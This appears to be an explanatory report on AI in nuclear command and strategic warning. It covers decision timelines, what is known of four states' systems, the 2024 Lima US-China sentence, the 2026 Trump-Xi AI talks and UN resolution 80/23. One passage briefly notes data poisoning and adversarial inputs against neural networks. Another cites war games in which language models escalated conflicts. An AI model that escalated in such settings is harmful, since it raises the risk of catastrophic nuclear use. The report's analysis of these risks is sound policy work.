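# Non-binding understandings between states on AI in nuclear command and strategic warning

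## What are nuclear command and strategic warning, and where does AI enter them?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each needs a way to decide whether to use them and a way to prevent unauthorized use. The system for doing this is called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold orders.

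Over the past few years, several of these states have declared, alone or together, that humans and not artificial intelligence (AI) will control the use of nuclear weapons. The declarations are not legally binding, and no inspectors verify compliance. How much they can govern depends partly on what a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system does and which of its tasks a machine could take over.

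The term NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) means different things in different countries. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024), gives NC3 five jobs: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, bringing decision-makers into a conference, receiving and carrying out presidential orders, and managing the forces. In China, Su, Wan and colleagues report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), the term refers mainly to the software and applications inside technical command systems. Two governments could therefore agree on a sentence about AI in NC3 but mean different things by it.

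NC3 also has to meet competing demands. Deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that the forces can strike under any circumstances, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) write of the American case in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The same system must prevent unauthorised use and let leaders talk to the other side in a crisis, two functions that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* lists alongside deterrence. A system that can send an order within minutes, while under attack, leaves little room to catch a mistake.

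Strategic warning is the part of NC3 that alerts leaders to a possible attack. Here, the term covers everything from intelligence signs days ahead to sensor alerts minutes ahead. American military usage often separates the two. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5119.01C* (2007), an instruction on nuclear command systems, uses "tactical warning" for detecting and assessing an attack in progress. Su and colleagues use the broader meaning, which includes early-warning systems as well as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

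### From a missile launch to a launch order

The American sequence is the best documented. Suppose Russia fires land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States. In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), a US infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust about one minute after launch. The satellite can see a missile well only while its engines burn, which lasts four to seven minutes.

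After that the missile coasts. Ground-based radars detect it as it rises above their horizon, and operators compare the radar tracks with the satellite data. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so a fault or a trick of the light that causes a false reading in one is less likely to affect the other. Crews in the early-warning centres must then judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading, and report up the chain of command.

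Senior commanders join the president in an emergency conference and explain the options for a nuclear response and the consequences of each. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. If the president does, a command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short coded order. The crews check its authentication codes and launch. The order takes minutes to transmit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, stresses that nobody can cancel it afterwards if the alarm turns out to be false.

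An ICBM takes less than thirty minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, according to NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*. The US launch process takes about two minutes for ICBMs and about twelve for submarine-launched missiles. That leaves at most 28 minutes to detect an attack, assess it, confer and decide if the US responds with ICBMs, or 18 if it responds with submarine-launched missiles.

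The president has only a fraction of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives a similar upper limit and adds that the briefing may last less than a minute. NTI estimates two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to get the ICBMs out of their silos. These estimates are all reconstructions, and they differ mainly in how much time they allow for the steps before and after the decision.

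A submarine can fire from much closer. A common rough estimate of the flight time from nearby waters is ten to fifteen minutes, which would leave little or no time to decide. India and Pakistan face the same problem because they are neighbours.

The pressure to decide quickly comes from the option to launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. The US government calls its version "launch under attack", and it is meant to fire the ICBMs before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* objects that most US warheads in service are on submarines at sea, which such an attack cannot reach, so deterrence no longer requires a quick launch from land. The president may also "ride out" the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Riding it out gives the president more time and lowers the risk of firing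 on a false alarm, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains, but any nuclear detonation on US soil would be a catastrophe in itself. Congress ordered a study of ways to lengthen presidential decision time, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues carried it out in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

### Old automation and new

Computers have been part of this sequence since the Cold War. A September 2025 technical primer from the Institute for Security and Technology describes AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades and calls only recent models "novel". Without this distinction, a promise to keep "AI" out of some nuclear function could, if read literally, forbid equipment that has been there for forty years.

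The older kind of AI follows if-then rules that engineers write from what human experts know. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls these "first wave" systems and compares them to airline autopilots and the automation in nuclear power plants. They are reliable in predictable conditions but often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee, because they can only apply the rules they have.

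Machine learning works the other way round. Engineers supply examples, and an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a model until its outputs fit them. No one writes the resulting rule, and it is often hard to say afterwards why the model reached a given answer. Horowitz and colleagues pointed to two further weaknesses. An adversary can alter an input so that a neural network misidentifies it with high confidence, and can tamper with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. In 2019 they judged such systems too immature to run without human control in nuclear operations, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt them late. The technology has advanced enormously since, but SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, still list attacks on a model's integrity among its main military vulnerabilities.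 (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.)

Large language models are machine-learning systems trained on huge quantities of text. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Su and colleagues argue that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a specialised model, which pushes developers towards large language models. That argument is open to doubt, since a language model has no more real nuclear crises to learn from than any other system.

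The shortage of real examples also affects some tasks more than others. Sensors record many missile tests and space launches, so a program that classifies exhaust plumes can learn from real data. There is no record of a large nuclear attack, so a model that predicts one has to learn from exercises, simulations and analogies, and its confidence estimates would be very hard to test.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) cites experiments and war games in which language models tended towards escalation when events moved fast. A possible reason it gives is that the text they train on contains more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. These studies date from 2024 and early 2025 and used models well behind today's, so newer ones may behave differently.

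### What AI could do at each step

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, focus on three subsystems: strategic warning, decision support, and adaptive targeting, which means revising targets and strike plans as events change. The possible tasks for AI, arranged by the sequence above, are as follows.

| Step | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
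|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, days to hours ahead | Sort reports and images, flag unusual activity, predict an attack | An exercise resembles preparation for war |
| Satellite and radar detection | Classify plumes and tracks, filter out clutter | A false alarm, or a missed attack |
| Assessment | Fuse all sources into one estimate | The single figure hides a disagreement between sensors |
| Conference and decision | Summarise the situation, draft options, revise targets | The leader sees too few options, or skewed ones |
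| Transmission of the order | Format messages and route them around damaged links | An error or intruder corrupts or delays the order |
| Launch | Execute an order, or fire on preset conditions | No person remains who could stop a mistake |

Prediction is among the most ambitious uses of AI in nuclear command and warning. *On the Radar* describes decision-support tools that examine patterns of behaviour and detect anomalies to make warning earlier and more accurate. Infrared satellites detect a physical event, whereas these tools work long before any missile is launched and produce a judgement about another government's intentions.

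Whether AI would give leaders more time is disputed. Su and colleagues allow that faster processing of sensor data could leave more minutes for the decision. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) surveys the work of Chinese analysts who worry that AI will instead compress decision times and, with thin or biased data, produce wrong assessments. Both can happen, because the software does not determine how the saved time is used. If a computer saves three minutes in assessment, a president can spend them thinking, or planners can build a faster response around them.

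States are drawn to the kinds of automation in the lower rows of the table for different reasons. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation could help a launch order get through when an attack has damaged communications, and that a regime that fears a coup might like a system that a few trusted people can run. They expect a state to be more willing to adopt risky automation the more it fears losing its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack).

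AI can also affect nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Chernavskikh and Palayer point to its use in delivery vehicles, such as missiles and drones, and in conventional forces. Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. US early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, so if a state used AI to mount a cyberattack on them for conventional reasons, it might look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

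### What is publicly known about four states

The public evidence is strongest for uses far from the launch decision, such as maintenance, manufacturing and imagery, and grows weaker for uses closer to warning and command. Saalman's survey, which covers three of the four states below, relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports, and many of its entries describe what AI could do for a system rather than what anyone has installed.

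The United States publishes the most on this subject. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. He also described a gap to bridge before the nuclear systems architecture could adopt AI, and a need for data scientists. This suggests that core US nuclear command systems contained little machine learning at the time, though Cotton gave no inventory. According to Saalman, the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center lists potential, though not necessarily current, uses of AI in systems directly on the path of a launch order: very-low-frequency receivers, communications terminals for aircrews, and the voice conferencing system for the president and other national leaders.

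Other American uses are better documented. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, published a strategy in March 2024 for using AI in design, manufacturing and stockpile surveillance. The national laboratories are also adopting commercial models. Under a partnership OpenAI announced in January 2025, up to 15,000 of their scientists were to use its systems for purposes including nuclear weapons security. Saalman also reports indications that AI supports maintenance and mission planning for the B-52H, a nuclear-capable bomber. None of these uses puts a model in the path that warning data takes from sensors to the president.

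China says much less about its command system. In a November 2025 white paper, the government wrote of building up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, but described no role for AI in them. Outside researchers believe that nuclear orders would go from the Central Military Commission straight to the launch units, and that China is adding early-warning satellites and new radars. Saalman reasonably infers that AI will sift the data from these sensors.

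Several projects suggest this. By 2015, the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation had begun work on deep learning for target recognition and on combining data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre in flight and are hard to track. In 2022, an AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the US aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Yuan describes Chinese military interest in AI for early warning, command and control, and decision-making in both the nuclear and conventional domains. This interest and these research contracts do not show that China's nuclear forces use the results.

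The clearest current Russian example is a weapon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon. Chernavskikh and Palayer write that it will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The familiar examples in warning and command are older and use rule-based automation. Oko, a partly automated Soviet satellite system, produced a false alarm in 1983. Perimeter is a Cold War system for passing on a launch order if an attack has cut off the leadership. Both show that Moscow has been willing to automate, but they are weak evidence about machine learning in Russian nuclear command today.

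India's official documents barely mention AI in nuclear command or warning. A 2003 government paper gives a Political Council under the prime minister sole power to authorise nuclear use. A Defence Ministry report of July 2022 lists many military applications of AI but does not contain the word "nuclear". The director of a state defence laboratory said in February 2025 that the laboratory uses AI to streamline missile production, including for the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have an AI accelerator for airborne imagery. Saalman considers it likely that the naval version ordered in 2025 uses AI for data fusion and tactical advice, but the details are unclear. None of these sources documents the use of AI in Indian nuclear warning or command.

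### What kinds of promise a state can make

A government can commit to the statement "no computer will order a nuclear launch" in several ways, which have very different consequences even though the wording is the same.

A treaty is binding under international law. Governments sign and usually ratify it, and the text may provide for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each side is complying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970, is the best-known nuclear example.

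A non-binding understanding is a commitment between states that they do not intend to be enforceable under international law. Diplomats may negotiate every word, and leaders may announce it. If one side breaks it, the other can protest, retaliate or walk away, but has no legal claim. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached such an understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

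China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is a unilateral pledge. So is the US commitment, in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. It applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on starting and ending nuclear use, and the word "informing" seems to extend it beyond the launch order to warning and assessment. A state can also drop such a pledge unilaterally, sometimes without anyone noticing. The Trump administration issued no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman finds it unclear whether the US pledge still stands, although nobody has explicitly overturned it.

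A confidence-building measure reduces misreading between rivals through information, contact or predictable conduct, without limiting their forces. Examples include advance notice of missile tests and hotlines between capitals. States can put such a measure in a treaty, agree to it informally or adopt it on their own, so the term does not indicate whether a measure is legally binding. A norm is looser still. It is a shared expectation about how states should behave, and it may be unwritten.

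## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed on one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. In 2026 Xi met Biden's successor, Donald Trump, three times. Those meetings produced a government dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding about AI in military decisions that the two sides describe very differently. As publicly reported, none of these outcomes mentions nuclear weapons or strategic warning.

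### Geneva, May 2024

Fudan University traces the AI dialogue to a summit between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Pakistan Today, 2024) summarises the account China's Foreign Ministry gave the next day. Yang Tao, the ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Each side explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. China argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and protested against US restrictions on Chinese AI. The ministry reported no new agreement but said both sides would carry out what their leaders had settled in San Francisco.

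The ministry also said the participants came from China's agencies for science, industry, economic planning, internet regulation and foreign affairs, and from the US National Security Council and the departments of State and Commerce. It listed no defence ministry or military command from either country. If the list is complete, nobody who runs nuclear forces took part. That fits the belief, reported in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, that the Geneva talks did not touch on nuclear decision-making.

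### The Lima sentence

Six months later the White House issued a statement on the Lima meeting, which Asia Financial quotes. It said the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for weighing the risks carefully and developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's summary of the meeting made the same point. China had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step towards addressing a long-term strategic risk.

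The wording commits the two countries to little. The leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not promise to do anything. "Maintain" implies that humans already control that decision in both countries, so neither government had to change a procedure or remove a machine. The wording also leaves "human control" undefined. The term covers a president who questions advisers about conflicting intelligence and, on a generous reading, one who approves a computer's recommendation within a minute.

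The principle that China joined in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the detection, assessment and drafting of options that come before it. It is narrower than the 2022 US pledge to keep a human in the loop, which also covers informing the president.

The sentence is broader than it looks in one respect, though, because it does not mention AI. It requires a human whatever machine might take the human's place, so it would rule out an old rule-based launch device as well as a neural network. The two governments therefore did not have to define AI, which would have been difficult because automation has long been part of nuclear operations. Only the second sentence mentions AI, in a general appeal for prudence.

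### How the sentence came about

Asia Financial reports that Washington had pressed Beijing for months to end its long resistance to nuclear arms talks. Official talks had resumed briefly and then stalled. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States and 1,710 by Russia. A statement about human control does not limit the size of either country's arsenal, which may be why Xi could accept it while the arms talks remained stalled. Biden wanted to steady the relationship before Trump took over.

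Participants in an unofficial dialogue between experts also claim some of the credit. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run this dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It is a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries that may inform governments. The participants described the dialogue's history at a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

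According to Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, the idea came up in July 2019 at a conference in Beijing, where Brookings asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two countries' experts could talk about AI. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the project at Brookings, recalled that trust was very low at the time and that there was much talk of an AI arms race. He reasoned that useful nuclear norms had first formed between two powers and then spread to others, so a norm on AI might do the same.

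By the time of the event, the dialogue had gone through 11 rounds, held in third countries and, during the pandemic, online. The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so a working group wrote a glossary, which the two institutions published in August 2024. The experts also discussed target identification, training data, system safety and compliance with international law. They found they agreed, among other things, that humans should stay in control of nuclear launch decisions.

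Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation and had been under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, said he was proud that the two presidents had "endorsed this principle" in Lima. That could be true even if the presidents did not get the principle from the experts. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation paid for the dialogue, went further, crediting the glossary with the progress on human control of nuclear weapons. Both men had a stake in the project, and neither explained in his opening remarks how the idea reached the officials who negotiated the statement.

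The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, instead credits the official Geneva talks with producing the Lima agreement. The talks may have helped by getting officials used to discussing AI with each other, but it is hard to see how they led directly to the agreement if the delegations neither included the military nor discussed nuclear decisions.

The Track II explanation is more convincing. The experts had discussed this exact principle, the glossary came out three months before the summit, and people with government experience took part on both sides. The Americans did not need persuading, since human control was already US policy, but the dialogue could have given them wording for the principle and evidence that influential Chinese figures would accept it. This is plausible, but it rests on the participants' own account. Xiao said that tension between the two countries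 had limited what the project achieved.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to aisafetychina. Talks resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, though the main documents from the visit do not mention them.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the leaders' talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not mention AI. Neither does the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which is largely about aircraft, farm goods and rare earths. The fact sheet covers the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea but not the two countries' own weapons. Both documents refer to a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". In nuclear theory, that term usually describes a situation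 in which neither side would gain by striking first. The Chinese text defines it much more loosely, as cooperation, competition within limits, manageable differences and an expectation of peace, so the phrase does not imply nuclear arms control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to speak of the AI talks, and a Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed his remarks on 19 May, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), Guo says that the two presidents "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Guo gave no agenda, but Bessent said he wanted to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors and thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

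On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. In The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent describes an American proposal for a "notification mechanism" that would cover national security incidents. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first its senior trade negotiators had held with the United States on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*.

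The 2026 dialogue developed among finance and trade officials, whereas diplomats and security advisers had led the Geneva talks. These economic officials can agree on how companies test a new AI model, but they do not operate early-warning satellites and would need military input to say anything precise about nuclear command.

Xi arrived in Washington that week. On the day of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'* reports that he also wanted their militaries to hold regular dialogue and improve crisis communication, but as reported he did not connect this to AI. In China's account of the talks, as Stan (2026) describes it in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed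 that the two sides continue the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

The summit between the United States and China ended on 25 September with an agreement on a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House announced the channel (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, The New Indian Express, 2026), and both governments confirmed it (*China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, New Vision, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which it said would meet by November.

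Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue and the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Either government could use the channel to warn the other promptly of a serious incident.

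A fault in an AI-assisted warning system could in principle count as such an incident. Xiao of Tsinghua had warned in May that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. But neither government has said publicly that the channel covers nuclear or other military systems, and press reports give different examples. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* mentions cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, and AI agents that had broken into government websites. Experts have proposed more specific designs for the channel.

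The American name for the dialogue adds the kind of confusion that the experts had spent years working on a glossary to avoid. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump's officials shorten it to SI and apply it to AI in general. Xi continued to speak of AI, at least in the official English versions of his remarks. In ordinary use, "super intelligence" suggests a system more intelligent than any human. If the term entered a written commitment, a government could argue that the commitment didn't cover most of the software in its warning system, such as a program that sorts radar tracks.

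### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent putting it in several ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

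These are different rules. The first covers every military decision, but it assumes that a machine makes the decision and calls for some human involvement. The other two cover only major actions and leave machines free to act alone in minor ones. "Involved" could mean that a person approves an action, watches it with the power to stop it, or only sets the system's instructions beforehand. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike, which Bessent did not specify. Neither government has publicly defined a "major" action, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

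The Chinese version is shorter and does not mention the military. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) follows the account of Xinhua, the state news agency. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Rediff (2026) set this beside Bessent's words and translated "safety risks" as "security risks", but the difference matters little because one Chinese word covers both. More importantly, Xinhua presents the line as Xi's proposal and does not report that Trump agreed to it, or that the two men had agreed on anything about weapons. Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington two months earlier.

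Xi may have privately accepted a rule on military AI that Beijing preferred not to publicise, or Bessent may have taken Xi's usual line about human control to apply to military AI. Reports of the meeting mention no Chinese denial, which slightly favours the first explanation. But neither government has published a text, so anyone who wants to hold China to the agreement can cite only an American minister's television interview.

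Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details and spoke of something still to come, whereas Bessent had described something already agreed. At the APEC summit, Trump had also said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

Nuclear weapons came up separately from AI in Shenzhen, and no reported statement from there connects the two. Bessent described a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration against nuclear war.

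### The formulas compared

| Occasion | Words or result | Who is bound | Decision covered | Nuclear weapons or warning named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (Pakistan Today) | Exchange of views on AI risks and governance | Nobody | None | Neither |
| Lima, November 2024 (Asia Financial) | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both countries, politically | Nuclear use | Nuclear weapons yes, warning no |
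| Beijing, May 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) | "launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" | Both governments, to hold talks | None | Neither |
| Washington, September 2026 (Berkowitz, New Vision) | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, to talk and set up the channel | None | Neither, as reported |
| Shenzhen, November 2026, US account (The Straits Times) | SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Both countries, politically | Major military actions, perhaps every military decision | Neither |
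| Shenzhen, November 2026, Chinese account (Global Times) | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Nobody; Xi urges it on both | None in particular | Neither |

If an AI system concluded from satellite and radar data that a missile attack was under way, and passed this to the president as a fact, the Lima sentence would not apply, because nobody would yet have decided to use a nuclear weapon. Bessent's rule against autonomy in major military actions would not apply either, because an assessment is not an action. His broadest wording might apply if declaring an attack counts as a "military decision", but that would be a very broad reading of a remark made on television.

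An AI system, acting alone, might launch a cyberattack on the other side's early-warning satellites during a conventional war. The Lima understanding would again not apply. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, would forbid the attack if it counted as major. If China did accept that version, it adds to Lima by covering one way that AI outside nuclear command could set off a nuclear crisis.

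### Did Lima survive the change of administration?

The substance of the Lima sentence probably still holds, though its exact status is unclear. China has the same leader, and nothing suggests he has changed his mind. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, treated the "consensus" on human control over nuclear weapons as still current and suggested building on it. He does not speak for the government, but Chinese experts seldom describe a leader's commitment as current when their government has dropped it.

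The evidence on the American side is indirect. A nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition, so a government that accepts Bessent's rule for bombing raids can hardly reject it for nuclear weapons. But his rule is looser than the Lima sentence, which requires human control of the decision. Bessent asks only that a human be "involved", and that would include an officer who presses a button on a computer's instruction.

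Bessent also did not mention nuclear weapons, and the two governments' main documents from Beijing contain nothing on the subject. The omission has some significance because officials repeat wording they want to preserve. The Shenzhen declaration against nuclear war, in which three leaders repeated an old sentence, shows that this is easy to do.

### November and December 2026

The White House had said that the dialogue would meet by November, but there is no known public report that it did. Officials could have met without announcing it, or the Americans may count the Shenzhen meeting, since Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes his claim on 10 November to have begun the work by "establishing a new dialogue", which would fit either explanation. The incident channel was also unfinished in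 mid-November. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja expected the two sides to settle its details in the coming days.

The dispute over computer chips has not stopped the talks so far. Xi criticised American export controls at the same Lima meeting that produced the sentence on nuclear weapons. Three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and two Chinese ministries objected. Greer had kept export controls off the AI agenda in New York, and Bessent insisted that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Keeping the issues separate makes it easier for the two governments to agree on human control while they disagree on other AI issues.

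The two presidents' next chance to meet was the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. About two weeks before it, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would have some kind of representation, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*. Neither report mentions AI as a subject for the summit.

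## What have the other nuclear-armed states and the United Nations said?

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and, by one account, Russia. But none of the nine voted in favour when the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems in December 2025. Most of the reasons they gave concerned the resolution's wording and where the issue should be discussed, rather than the principle.

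### The three-power pledge of 2022

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the broadest promise. In 2022 they jointly pledged human control of nuclear use at the review conference that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold about every five years. France repeated the pledge for all three at the United Nations on 31 October 2025. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three states commit to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

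The word "informing" means the text also covers strategic warning, as in the American human-in-the-loop pledge of the same year. The Lima sentence leaves strategic warning out. The word "critical" is the weak point, because each government can decide for itself which actions count as critical.

The repetition in 2025 is also evidence that the American pledge, whose status Saalman found unclear, survived the change of administration. Nine months into Trump's second term, his diplomats endorsed a joint statement with almost the same wording. Three days later, the American delegate referred the other members to that statement, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

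The three governments wanted their rivals to make similar statements. In 2024, before the Lima meeting, the State Department arms control official Paul Dean told reporters that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. He suggested doing this among the P5, the five permanent members of the Security Council and the only countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. China responded, in effect, with the narrower Lima sentence.

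### Russia, India and Pakistan

Russia's position is the least clear of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists Russia among the states that have affirmed human control. Yet Dean was still asking for a Russian statement in 2024, so the United States evidently did not think it had one. Russia may have made one since, or the association may be counting something looser than the allies' pledge. Russia has not joined that pledge or the Lima statement.

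Speaking for India at a UN disarmament meeting on 19 October 2026, member of parliament Manish Tewari said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions", and that India espouses "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". The quoted words cover only the decision, as in Lima, and do not describe India's own arrangements, though News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) presents them as a demand for a human in the loop. In the same speech, Tewari said India was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment. The article reports no such offer on human control.

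Pakistan has criticised the UN's approach to the subject. The published summaries of this criticism contain no pledge by Pakistan, though it may have made one elsewhere.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel and North Korea voted against the UN resolution without explaining why. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a list kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes neither among the delegations that gave reasons. It is therefore unclear from their votes whether they object to human control or only to the UN discussing it.

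Israel has an obvious reason to keep quiet: it neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and a statement about who would decide to fire them would come close to confirming it. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. That could mean orders given to officers in advance, with no machine involved, but it still gives other states reason to worry.

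### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico, which proposed the resolution, began consulting other governments in July 2025 and submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. None of the six has nuclear weapons. The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. Such resolutions are not legally binding, even when they use strong verbs such as "demands".

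The first three paragraphs of the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) place the subject within nuclear disarmament. They state that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons is an absolute guarantee against their use, and that reducing risk in the meantime is no substitute. The fourth paragraph notes that states are building AI into weapons and into the systems that support military operations.

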